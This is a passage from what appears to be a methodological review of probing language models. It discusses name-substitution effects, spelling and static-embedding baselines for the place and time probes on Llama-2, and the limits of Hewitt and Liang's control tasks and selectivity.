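Another approach is to replace a name with one that should make no difference. *What's in a Name?* (2020) did this with BERT models trained for particular tasks, trying 50 replacements in each text. When the task was to work out which expressions in a document refer to the same person, only 13% of the documents kept the same predictions under all 50 names. Accuracy (F1 score) ranged from 60.9 with the worst name for each document to 87.9 with the best. Changing a company's name made less difference when the task was to recognise paraphrases, and 87% of those predictions never changed. In a question-answering task, with ten replacements per text instead of 50, the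 score fell only from 82.0 to 81.9.

Picking the worst of 50 names exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change, but the experiment still shows that BERT's processing can depend on a name even when it doesn't matter who the name refers to. Neither the name's frequency in the task's training data nor its number of tokens explained the differences. In one suggestive case, the tokenizer split the "Injuin" of "Injuin Joe" into "In" and "juin". A grammar-correction model then deleted "Injuin" and left "Joe", perhaps because it treated "In" as a stray preposition.

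The BERT results are now mostly of historical interest, but name effects also appear in later models. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) applied Poerner and colleagues' filters to 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, completes all of them correctly, but Saynova and colleagues judged that it had probably relied on a shortcut, such as a typical name, for 510 of them.

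They then gave invented names to GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama-2. No model can have memorised where a nonexistent person was born, so a confident answer must come from the name or the wording. To compare these guesses with memorised facts, they scrambled the name in the input and restored the original activations piece by piece to see which brought the answer back. Middle-layer activations at the name's last token mattered most for memorised facts, but no position stood out for guesses about invented people.

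This is mildly encouraging for the place and time probes. They read activations at the last token of a name, in layers well into the model, where Llama-2 seems to retrieve facts about entities it learned about in training. But a probe can use spelling clues that the model doesn't use. Saynova and colleagues also saw signs of name-based guessing for subjects other than people, and had no filter to catch it.

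The most recent tests leave the source of the effect less clear. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models can detect insincere politeness, renamed the characters in 508 questions without changing the dialogue, ranks or relationships. Four of the five models lost an average of 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points, and Qwen3.8-Max lost the most. Recognising the original characters may have helped the models, or the new names may have made the scenes harder to follow. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced made-up personal names with real ones and found no consistent gain or loss across languages and models.

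In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were popular, typical of white people or of older generations, and less stereotypically male. A first name on its own doesn't identify anyone, so these tendencies must come from associations with the name.

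### Clues in the place and time datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark took several precautions against leakage in their six lists of names. The table sets these beside clues that remain.

| Dataset | Example | Precaution | Clue that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | "Iowa's Dallas County" | State or province moved to the front | The state's name; regional spellings |
| US places | "Columbia University" | Most duplicate city and county names dropped | ZIP codes; states in the names of colleges |
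| New York City places | "Borden Avenue Bridge" | Buildings in one complex kept on the same side of the split | Names of streets and neighbourhoods |
| Historical figures | "Blanche of Castile" | None described | Forms of name typical of a period |
| Songs, films and books | "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" | Works by one creator kept on the same side of the split | The creator's period |
| Headlines | "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" | None described | Vocabulary typical of a year |

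Gurnee and Tegmark kept the state or province in the names of world places because many of these places were obscure, or ambiguous without it. Moving the state or province to the front of the name leaves it in the input, and the probe is then likely to read a token such as "County", which is itself a clue to the country.

The digits of US postal codes (ZIP codes) indicate location. The first digit runs from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the West Coast. For example, 10001 is in Manhattan and 90210 is in Beverly Hills. Leaving a state out of a probe's training data doesn't remove this clue, because neighbouring states often share a first digit. Codes in Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin all begin with 5, so a probe that had never trained on Iowa could still place its ZIP codes in the upper Midwest.

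For historical figures, even a very crude clue could explain much of the variation in dates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of the names have the form "Blanche of Castile" and belong to people who died around 1250 on average, while the remaining 80% died around 1850. Within each group, the dates have a standard deviation of 200 years. The overall average is 1730, and a predictor that only checks for the word "of" would have

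R² = (0.2 × 480² + 0.8 × 120²) / (0.2 × 480² + 0.8 × 120² + 200²) ≈ 0.59

The numerator is the variance between the two groups, and the denominator adds the variance within them.

The titles of songs, films and books appeared with their creators' names because many titles are too generic to identify a work. Splitting the data by creator prevents the probe from learning Queen's average release date from some songs and applying it to others, but the language model can still supply that information. If Llama-2 associates Queen with the 1970s, a probe can give every Queen song a date in that decade without any information about when each one was released. Researchers could test for this by subtracting each creator's average from both the predicted and the true dates and checking whether the remaining differences correlate. They wouldn't if the probe read only the creator's period.

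The headlines are a harder case because their words describe the event. For example, "Socially Distanced" is strong evidence for 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark kept headlines from the first ten pages of the newspaper and from particular news desks, and removed any with a question mark. They wanted headlines about events that a reader could date, which may have favoured headlines with such clues in their wording.

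### A baseline built from spelling

A simple way to measure these clues is to run the same regression with the spelling in place of the activations. For each name, the researcher counts every sequence of one to four characters and puts the counts in a row of a matrix X. A special symbol marks the end of the name, so that the final "sk" in "Tomsk" counts separately from the "sk" in "Nebraska". The baseline is then the matrix of weights B that minimises

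‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

This is the probe's formula with X instead of A. The researcher should use the same training and test names as for the probe and choose λ in the same way. A word-level version has one column for each word, such as "Iowa's", "Dallas" or "County". It ignores word order, so moving the state to the front of the name would not change what it can learn.

Some spelling-based baselines are much better than others. In Inoshita's test, the simple SVM beat two pre-trained language models fine-tuned for the task, which got 45.0% and 44.6% of nationalities right. But fastText, a shallow neural network that also used character sequences, got only 25.3%. Anyone who had tried only fastText would have underestimated by about half how much information names contain about nationality.

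If the baseline matches the probe, as Garg reported for New York City, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has learned about the places themselves. If the probe does better, the extra accuracy could still come partly from spelling. The baseline learns from fewer than 40,000 names, whereas Llama-2 trained on about two trillion tokens of text and could have learned the meaning of a rare ending that appears only once in the dataset.

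A researcher could use invented names, like those that Saynova and colleagues used, to test whether spelling alone is enough to place a town. They could make up towns with typically Russian, Welsh or Japanese names and run them through the language model and the trained probe. If the probe put the invented "-sk" towns in Siberia, the spelling must have been enough for that prediction. This would not show how much the probe relies on spelling for Novosibirsk, because Llama-2 may process a city that appeared in its training data differently from a name that did not.

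## How much do fixed word vectors recover without a language model?

The words that appear near a place name in text provide more information about its location than its spelling does. "Tucson" and "Tulsa" look alike, but Tucson turns up in articles about Arizona and Tulsa in articles about Oklahoma. Static embeddings capture these patterns, so researchers can use them to measure how well a probe performs with word associations alone.

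### How word use comes to reflect distance

Texts tend to mention nearby places together. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which lie in different countries but often appear together because a bridge connects them. The usual measure of how strongly two words i and j go together is their pointwise mutual information:

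PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and P(i) P(j) is how often they would by chance. Word embedding methods fit vectors whose dot products are close to the PMI values. If PMI falls steadily with distance, the vectors have to reflect distance too.

Suppose four cities on the Trans-Siberian Railway each lie about 10 degrees of longitude from the next, and the association between two cities halves with each step between them. The numbers are invented.

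| | Omsk | Novosibirsk | Krasnoyarsk | Irkutsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omsk | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Novosibirsk | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Krasnoyarsk | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Irkutsk | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

After their average is subtracted, vectors whose dot products reproduce this table vary most along a single direction, and the cities' positions along it are proportional to −2, −1, 1 and 2. A straight line fitted to these positions matches the real longitudes with an R² of 0.98, although the table contains no longitudes. The table would be the same if east and west were swapped, so only the probe's labels show which end is east.

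*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* proves a general version of this for evenly spaced words. If the association between two words depends only on the distance between them, each main component of the vectors is a wave across the map or timeline. The largest components are normally the longest waves, which separate one side of the map from the other, and the smaller ones add detail. A linear probe recovers a coordinate by adding the waves together. According to the paper's bound, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

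This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's check that uses a few principal components. A probe on word embeddings should also be able to put places in roughly the right order before it can predict their coordinates.

US states are not evenly spaced, so the *Symmetry* paper calculated the expected waves numerically and compared them by eye with word vectors trained on Wikipedia, vectors from Google's EmbeddingGemma, and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The patterns looked similar. But for Gemma 2 2B, the paper left out the largest component because that component mainly picked out states with two tokens in their names, such as New York and West Virginia. Tokens also affected the model's activations for calendar years. Gemma 2 2B reads each digit as a separate token, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resembled one another.

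Years otherwise behave much like places on a line. In Wikipedia, the association between two years falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. The resulting timeline has kinks at the two world wars, which the paper attributes to the many articles about events in those years.

Two places don't have to appear in the same text for their vectors to end up close together. The *Symmetry* paper removed every association between one month and another from the Wikipedia data, and the word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which is also a verb). A handful of seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", was enough to recover the order. The paper predicts the same for geography. For example, Omsk and Irkutsk both appear near "ruble" and "Siberia", which would link them even if no article mentioned both.

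### Maps from text before Llama-2

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) drew a rough map of 50 large US cities from newspaper text. They used latent semantic analysis, which compresses counts of how often each word appears in each paragraph into 300 numbers per word. They measured the similarity of every pair of city names and, without using any coordinates, arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The correlation between mapped and real positions was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

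State names could explain some of this, because newspaper stories often open with a city and its state. To rule that out, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, so the result did not depend on the newspaper format. But these counts produced only a rough map, even with about 250,000 times as much text.

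*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that this method could not have distinguished its map from one with north and south reversed. A probe avoids that problem because it trains on real coordinates. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), Gupta, Boleda and colleagues trained regressions to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from Word2Vec vectors, which are static embeddings from Google trained on 100 billion words of news. For cities absent from the regressions' training data, the correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.88. The raw similarity of the vectors correlated at only −0.45 with distance (negative because similar cities should be close together), so the training labels contributed a great deal.

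For countries, the correlation was only 0.49. One likely reason is that the training data usually includes other cities from a new city's country, whereas a new country has no such examples. Some errors followed cultural associations. The regression placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, and moved Central American countries towards South America.

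The same method could predict a country's international calling code, which shows how easy it is to over-interpret a probe. Calling codes follow geography, with codes starting with 2 assigned to Africa and those starting with 4 to western and northern Europe. A regression can therefore get close to the code by using regional information in the vectors, even if they contain no information about telephones. The method did worse than guessing the average for the numeric country codes used in international standards, which run roughly in alphabetical order.

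Konkol and colleagues also predicted coordinates from word vectors in 2017, which Barenholtz cites as a precedent. None of these studies compared static embeddings with language models, but Liétard and colleagues did, using 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name in short sentences such as "She moved to X", averaged the activations from the last four layers, and compared probes on these averages with probes on Word2Vec vectors. The table shows how much of the error each probe removed relative to a probe trained on the same cities with shuffled locations.

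| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.498 | 0.666 |
| BERT-base | 0.454 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 0.555 | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.398 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.466 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 | 0.424 |

Only BERT-large beat Word2Vec with a linear probe, and none of the language models beat it with a nonlinear probe. The predictions were all poor, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

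Barenholtz says that Gurnee and Tegmark dismissed this study as limited to a few hundred cities and small models. The criticism about the number of cities is wrong, but the one about model size is fair. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, so the result is weak evidence about models the size of Llama-2. Word2Vec also had an advantage, since Google trained it on at least 30 times as much text as BERT.

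### Static vectors against Llama-2

Barenholtz ran static embeddings on the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, a comparison both sides had left out. The regression method and the split between training and test names stayed the same, and only the vectors changed. The latest version of the paper drops an earlier analysis of 272 cities and also covers probes for pain and emotion.

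Averaged word vectors are the simplest of these. Each name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, regardless of word order. Layer 0 of a language model is also a kind of static embedding. The table compares both with later layers, using 6,690 places and 7,316 historical figures absent from training. "Within country" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both, and "within century" is the equivalent for years of death. Barenholtz chose the best layer without using the test names.

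| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within country, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec, average of words | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average of tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
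| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Fixed word vectors recover about half the variance. Llama-2's layer 0 predicts coordinates about as well as GloVe and Word2Vec do. It predicts years of death less well if the probe uses only the last token, but averaging all the tokens in the name removes that difference. The rest of Llama-2's accuracy therefore comes from its later layers. The larger size of its vectors doesn't explain it, because reducing them from 4,096 dimensions to GloVe's 300 lowered R² by at most 0.02.

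Individual words suggest what a probe on GloVe could be using. Barenholtz checked which words had vectors most similar to those of place names in each compass direction. British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" were associated with places further east, "ucla" and "purdue" with places further west, and "dengue" and "mozambican" with the south. These words are only illustrations, because they are the most extreme of nearly 16,000, but none of them is a coordinate. When Barenholtz removed the directions in GloVe that correspond to country names, R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for similar sets of random words. Most of the signal remained, so it doesn't depend on a small set of words.

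### What changes when the vector belongs to the right entity

Averaging word vectors gives every Springfield the same vector and mixes Thomas Cromwell with Oliver Cromwell and every other Thomas. Llama-2 may do better only because it identifies who or what the name refers to.

To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, a static embedding that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. Training adjusts this vector to predict which words appear around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. The vector still doesn't depend on context, but it belongs to one place or person. Such vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the table covers only test names that have one.

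| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within country, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Within century | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 years |
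| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 years |

Entity vectors raise R² by 0.13 to 0.18 over word vectors trained on the same text. Barenholtz concludes that they match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

But this depends on which score is used. The entity vectors and Pythia have almost the same R² for places, although the typical error of the entity vectors is twice as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places on the wrong continent can outweigh many accurate predictions. Pythia must usually get close and occasionally miss by a very long way, while the entity vectors are more often moderately wrong. A typical error of 2,448 kilometres would put many European cities in North Africa or the Middle East. Llama-2's typical error is 758 kilometres, about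 a third as large, even though its R² is only about 0.1 higher.

The difference is smaller for years of death, where the median error is 84 years for Llama-2 and 109 for the entity vectors. So word associations can produce a high R² even when the predictions are less accurate than Llama-2's.

### What a country or century label explains

Barenholtz argues that most of Llama-2's lead comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. The argument relies on oracles, which are predictors given only an item's true group. The country oracle, described earlier, beats every probe, and the century oracle's R² rounds to 1.00. Within these groups, every representation orders items poorly.

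The century oracle is less informative than it seems. The deaths span almost 2,800 years, so knowing the century already places a death on that timeline to within a few decades. Llama-2's median error across all the test figures is 95 years, so it probably puts most of them in the wrong century.

The low correlations within groups also need a comparison. Suppose that a probe reads a real map or timeline, blurred by random errors of the same size everywhere. A well-calibrated prediction then equals R² times the true value plus noise, and the noise has a variance of R²(1 − R²), if the total variance of the true values is 1. If a share w of that total lies within groups, the correlation within groups should be

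r = 1 / √(1 + (1 − R²) / (R² w))

Calculated from Barenholtz's figures, w is 0.004 for years of death within centuries and 0.04 for latitude within countries. The table compares the correlations this formula predicts with those Barenholtz measured.

| Representation | Within century, expected | Within century, measured | Latitude within country, expected | Latitude within country, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
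| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

For years of death, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would produce, so they are not evidence that the probes rely on separate labels for centuries. Probes this inaccurate couldn't order people within a century even if Llama-2 had a perfectly continuous timeline.

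Barenholtz's argument is much stronger for places. All three representations order places within countries less well than a blurred map would, so some of their accuracy probably comes from sorting places by country. Llama-2 comes closest to the blurred map and GloVe is furthest. The comparison is only rough, because the blurred map has equally large errors everywhere and real errors vary by place.

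A new probe trained on Llama-2's activations with country membership removed ordered places within countries better than the original probe had. The same happened with Pythia, where the correlations rose to 0.47 for latitude and 0.49 for longitude.

That finer information could still consist of word associations. To check, Barenholtz also subtracted whatever GloVe could predict beyond the country. The correlations for Llama-2 fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39, whereas removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So a linear map could not recover most of the ordering within countries from GloVe's vectors for the words in the name. But GloVe is a weak baseline here because its vectors don't identify which entity the name refers to. The entity vectors would be a fairer test, since they order places within countries better than GloVe.

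### Leaving out a continent or a period

Like the Llama-2 probe, the probes on every other representation failed on continents left out of their training data. Probes on the word vectors and language models had R² values between −0.94 and −0.22, and those on the entity vectors had values of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. The median longitude error for the Americas was more than 140 degrees for each of GloVe, Word2Vec, Pythia and Llama-2.

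These scores show that Llama-2 has no special ability to place a continent missing from the probe's training examples, at least through a linear probe. They are weaker evidence that it has no map. According to the *Symmetry* paper, the vectors encode position as a set of waves, and a linear probe weights the waves so that they add up to a straight line. Training fits the sum to that line only where there are examples. Without examples from the Americas, the sum can bend away from the line over the Atlantic, so the probe could fail this test even if the map made of waves were perfectly regular.

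Leaving out each of Barenholtz's five periods of history did separate the representations.

| Representation | R² on omitted periods |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.11 |
| GloVe | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | −0.27 |

The entity vectors matched Llama-2 at predicting years of death when the people tested came from familiar periods. For unfamiliar periods, the vectors did worse than guessing the average, while Llama-2 did slightly better than the average, with an R² of 0.19. That is far from a reliable timeline, and the entity vectors cover only 63% of the people, but the result is some evidence that the language models arrange periods in a more consistent order than static vectors do.

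### What a matching baseline proves

Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests, and says explicitly that language models may still have internal models of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the world, and they took their probe results as evidence for the second. Static embeddings clearly belong in the first category. If they can support much of the same decoding, high probe accuracy can't settle which of the two language models learn.

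The comparison may well be unfair to Llama-2, mainly because the entity is already identified when its Wikipedia2Vec vector is looked up. Llama-2 has to identify the entity from a string of tokens, which may be most of the task when the name is ambiguous. Barenholtz accepts this and calls the entity vectors an existence proof, not an equal competitor. They show that fixed associations are enough for a high score once the entity is known.

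Wikipedia2Vec also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset's names. This probably helps more than the shared source alone would suggest, because an article about a village usually links to its district and country, and training makes the village's vector predictive of those links. The baseline still learns only associations between words and articles, but these are hardly superficial, since for a Russian village they come close to encoding that it is in Russia.

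Another limitation is that Barenholtz tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B. Gurnee and Tegmark's 70B model scored somewhat higher on world places, so the gap between static vectors and language models should be wider at that size. R² alone can't show whether the larger model also orders places better within countries.

These objections all assume that a good enough baseline would count against a map, but one can reject that assumption. Llama-2 learned from text, so whatever it knows about geography must have come from patterns in text. Finding the information in those patterns shows where the model got it, but not what the model built from it. Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same 50 cities on a blank sheet, and the students' average positions correlated with the maps derived from the newspapers. They suggest that people may also learn some of their geography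 from language, but the correlation is no reason to think the students lacked a mental map.

The *Symmetry* paper takes the same view of language models. It argues that co-occurrence explains why their activations contain maps "represented as curved sheets", but doesn't treat this as a reason to doubt the maps. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* goes further by arguing that even a geographical map doesn't strictly require spatial computation. If so, a static embedding is a poor example of a system without a map, because it may contain a blurred one. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between raw similarity and distance without using a probe, which suggests that static embeddings do contain one.

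This reply is convincing within its limits, but it makes the original result much less interesting. If GloVe has a map, then a model can have a map in this sense without understanding sentences or reasoning about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark's accuracy figures would then be evidence that Llama-2 has something GloVe also has. To show more, a researcher has to identify something that fixed vectors lack, such as Llama-2's better ordering of places within countries or its small advantage on unfamiliar periods.

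The clearest limitation of fixed word vectors is that a word has the same vector in every context. In the *Symmetry* paper's word vectors, "May" is out of place among the months because the word also expresses permission and hope. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a language model's activations for the months become more circular from layer to layer.

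## What do control tasks and selectivity measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers can also test a probe by keeping the activations and changing the labels. If a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the language model, its success on the real labels may owe more to the probe than to the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard test of this kind. The test works well for grammar, because most words in a test set also appear in the probe's training data, but it transfers badly to probes for places and people, which researchers usually test on names absent from that data.

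### Random labels for familiar words

Hewitt and Liang started with part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags. For each word type v (a distinct word), they drew a random tag C(v). A sentence x₁, …, x_T then has the labels C(x₁), …, C(x_T). If the tag drawn for "dog" is adverb, every "dog" in the collection is labelled an adverb. They drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so the control task has roughly the same mix of labels as the real one.

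Learning that "dog" is an adverb doesn't help with "cat". To do well, the probe has to recognise each word from its activation and store that word's tag in its own weights. Selectivity compares this with the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They made a similar control for a syntax task in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, they again drew at random whether each word type would always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

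The table shows their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two such layers. The simplest probe is linear for tags and bilinear for dependencies. The others are neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Dependencies, real | Dependencies, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
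| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the networks can also memorise nearly all the random tags, so they could have got close to their 97.3% accuracy on real tags by storing a tag for each word. That accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo groups words by part of speech. The linear probe gets only 71.2% of the random tags right, so it could not have got close to 97.3% by memorising.

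### Which limits on a probe helped

Hewitt and Liang then tried to reduce the networks' ability to memorise without hurting their grammar. For tags, shrinking the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 worked best. It raised the selectivity of the network with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped with tags, because general rules take fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. For dependencies, using less data reduced accuracy too much. A penalty on large weights worked for both tasks, but only at the right strength.

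Dropout, the most popular method at the time, mostly failed to raise selectivity. It switches off a random share of the units during training. When that share was 40%, the selectivity of the network with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on tags. The simplest probes benefited, and the selectivity of the bilinear one rose from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for tags, although it helped the networks somewhat with dependencies.

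The control task has since become a routine check. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe on activations from RoBERTa, a 2019 model. The probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, and they took the 33-point selectivity as a sign that the probe was acceptable. But they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real one had needed. Random tags probably take longer to learn, so some of the 33 points may reflect unfinished training.

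Hewitt and Liang's control task measures memorisation only because each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that every probing study report a control task, which it describes as assigning random labels to inputs. If a researcher took that literally and drew a new label for each occurrence of a word, the test labels would be unpredictable, so every probe would score at chance on the control and look highly selective.

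### Comparing the layers of ELMo

Earlier studies had found that probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity could explain the difference, since the first layer is closer to the word embeddings. They compared both layers with an untrained one, which takes ELMo's trained word embeddings and mixes information between words using random weights. The control accuracies in the table are calculated from the other two figures they report.

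| Representation | Linear, real | Linear, control | Selectivity | One hidden layer, real | One hidden layer, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second layer may represent parts of speech just as well, and that probes on the first layer may do better only because words are easier to identify there. They add that the pattern holds for every probe and both tasks, but in their results the bilinear probe for dependencies is slightly more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

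Selectivity also can't show that a probe used word identity for the real task, only that it could have. The linear probe on the second layer still gets 65.2% of the random tags right, so the activations there distinguish most words well enough for a probe to use their identity.

The untrained layer shows a more serious limit. A linear probe on it reaches 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, even though the layer has learned nothing about how words combine. This is probably because trained word embeddings place similar words close together. Nouns are near other nouns, so real tags follow the arrangement of the vectors and random tags don't. A control task therefore detects a probe that works like the earlier lookup table, which stored a separate longitude for each city, but not one that works like the "-sk" rule, because such a rule also fails on random labels. High selectivity means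 that the labels fit some structure in the activations, which word associations alone can provide.

### Why the control fails on unfamiliar names

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Applying them to facts about entities is also difficult, even though a name is much like a word, because a city's name usually occurs only once in a probing dataset.

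Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on a control task has a ceiling. A probe can know the random label of a test word only if the same word type was in the training data. For all other words it has to guess. Pimentel and colleagues give the exact score of the best possible strategy, a lookup table that falls back on the most common label. If u is the share of test words whose type is absent from training, and m is how often the most common label is right for those words, the accuracy is

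1 − u(1 − m)

Suppose 3% of the words in a grammar test are unfamiliar and m is 13%. The ceiling is then 97.4%, which leaves plenty of room to measure memorisation. But if each name occurs once and the researcher splits the data by name, every test name is unfamiliar, so u is 1 and the ceiling drops to m. For a numerical target such as latitude, the best guess is the average, which gives an R² of about zero.

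Selectivity is then the real score minus zero, so for latitude it would be about 0.88 for Llama-2-7B and about 0.47 for averaged GloVe vectors. Any predictor that does better than guessing would look selective, including one that uses only spelling. This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment, but published results fit it.

Liétard and colleagues adapted the control task for their probes of city locations. They shuffled the locations among the cities, trained the probe again and averaged the error over ten shuffles. Because they measured errors in kilometres, they replaced selectivity with a ratio, which they call probe error reduction:

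PER = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

If the average error is 3,000 kilometres with real locations and 6,000 with shuffled ones, PER is 0.5. They trained on a random 80% of the cities and tested on the rest, so a probe trained on shuffled locations could do little better than placing every test city near the middle of the data. PER therefore measures nearly the same thing as R², and the two would be identical if the errors were squared and the control probe always predicted the average.

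A control probe can also do worse than predicting the average if it fits the shuffled labels too closely, which inflates PER. When Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models on the real populations but the best PER, 0.372, because its control error was even larger.

They used ordinary selectivity for another task, in which the probe decided whether two countries share a border. Control accuracy was close to chance for every model, between 0.49 and 0.52, so subtracting it added no information beyond the real accuracy. Selectivity was 0.36 for the static Word2Vec vectors and ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 for the language models.

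Testing the control on names from the training data would let it measure memorisation again. In ordinary regression with p features and n examples, randomly shuffled targets give an expected R² of p/(n − 1) on the training examples. A probe with 4,096 features, trained on all 39,585 of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, could therefore memorise about 10% of the variance in shuffled latitudes. With the 8,192 features of the 70B model, the figure is about 21%, and the penalty in ridge regression would lower both. So these linear probes have some capacity to memorise, but far too little to store the whole map. However, testing on new names already rules out pure memorisation, and a control tested on training names doesn't address word associations or spelling.

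### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but reject selectivity as a way of choosing between probes. They object mainly that it rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, including its words. They also think that a control task is a poor imitation of grammar, because each word always has the same label, which isn't true of real text.

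Hewitt and Liang and Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their network often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun when it should have been singular. They suggest that the network was combining a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. They take this as evidence that a powerful probe can misrepresent the model. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more powerful probes made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who wants to know what information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available. That is right for measuring how much information is present, but a probe that builds the distinction between singular and plural names from other clues can still give the wrong impression of whether ELMo itself separates them.

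Their alternative is to simplify the activations and keep the real labels. A control function c turns the activation R into something with less information, such as a fixed vector for the word. The gain is what the full activation adds:

G = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R))

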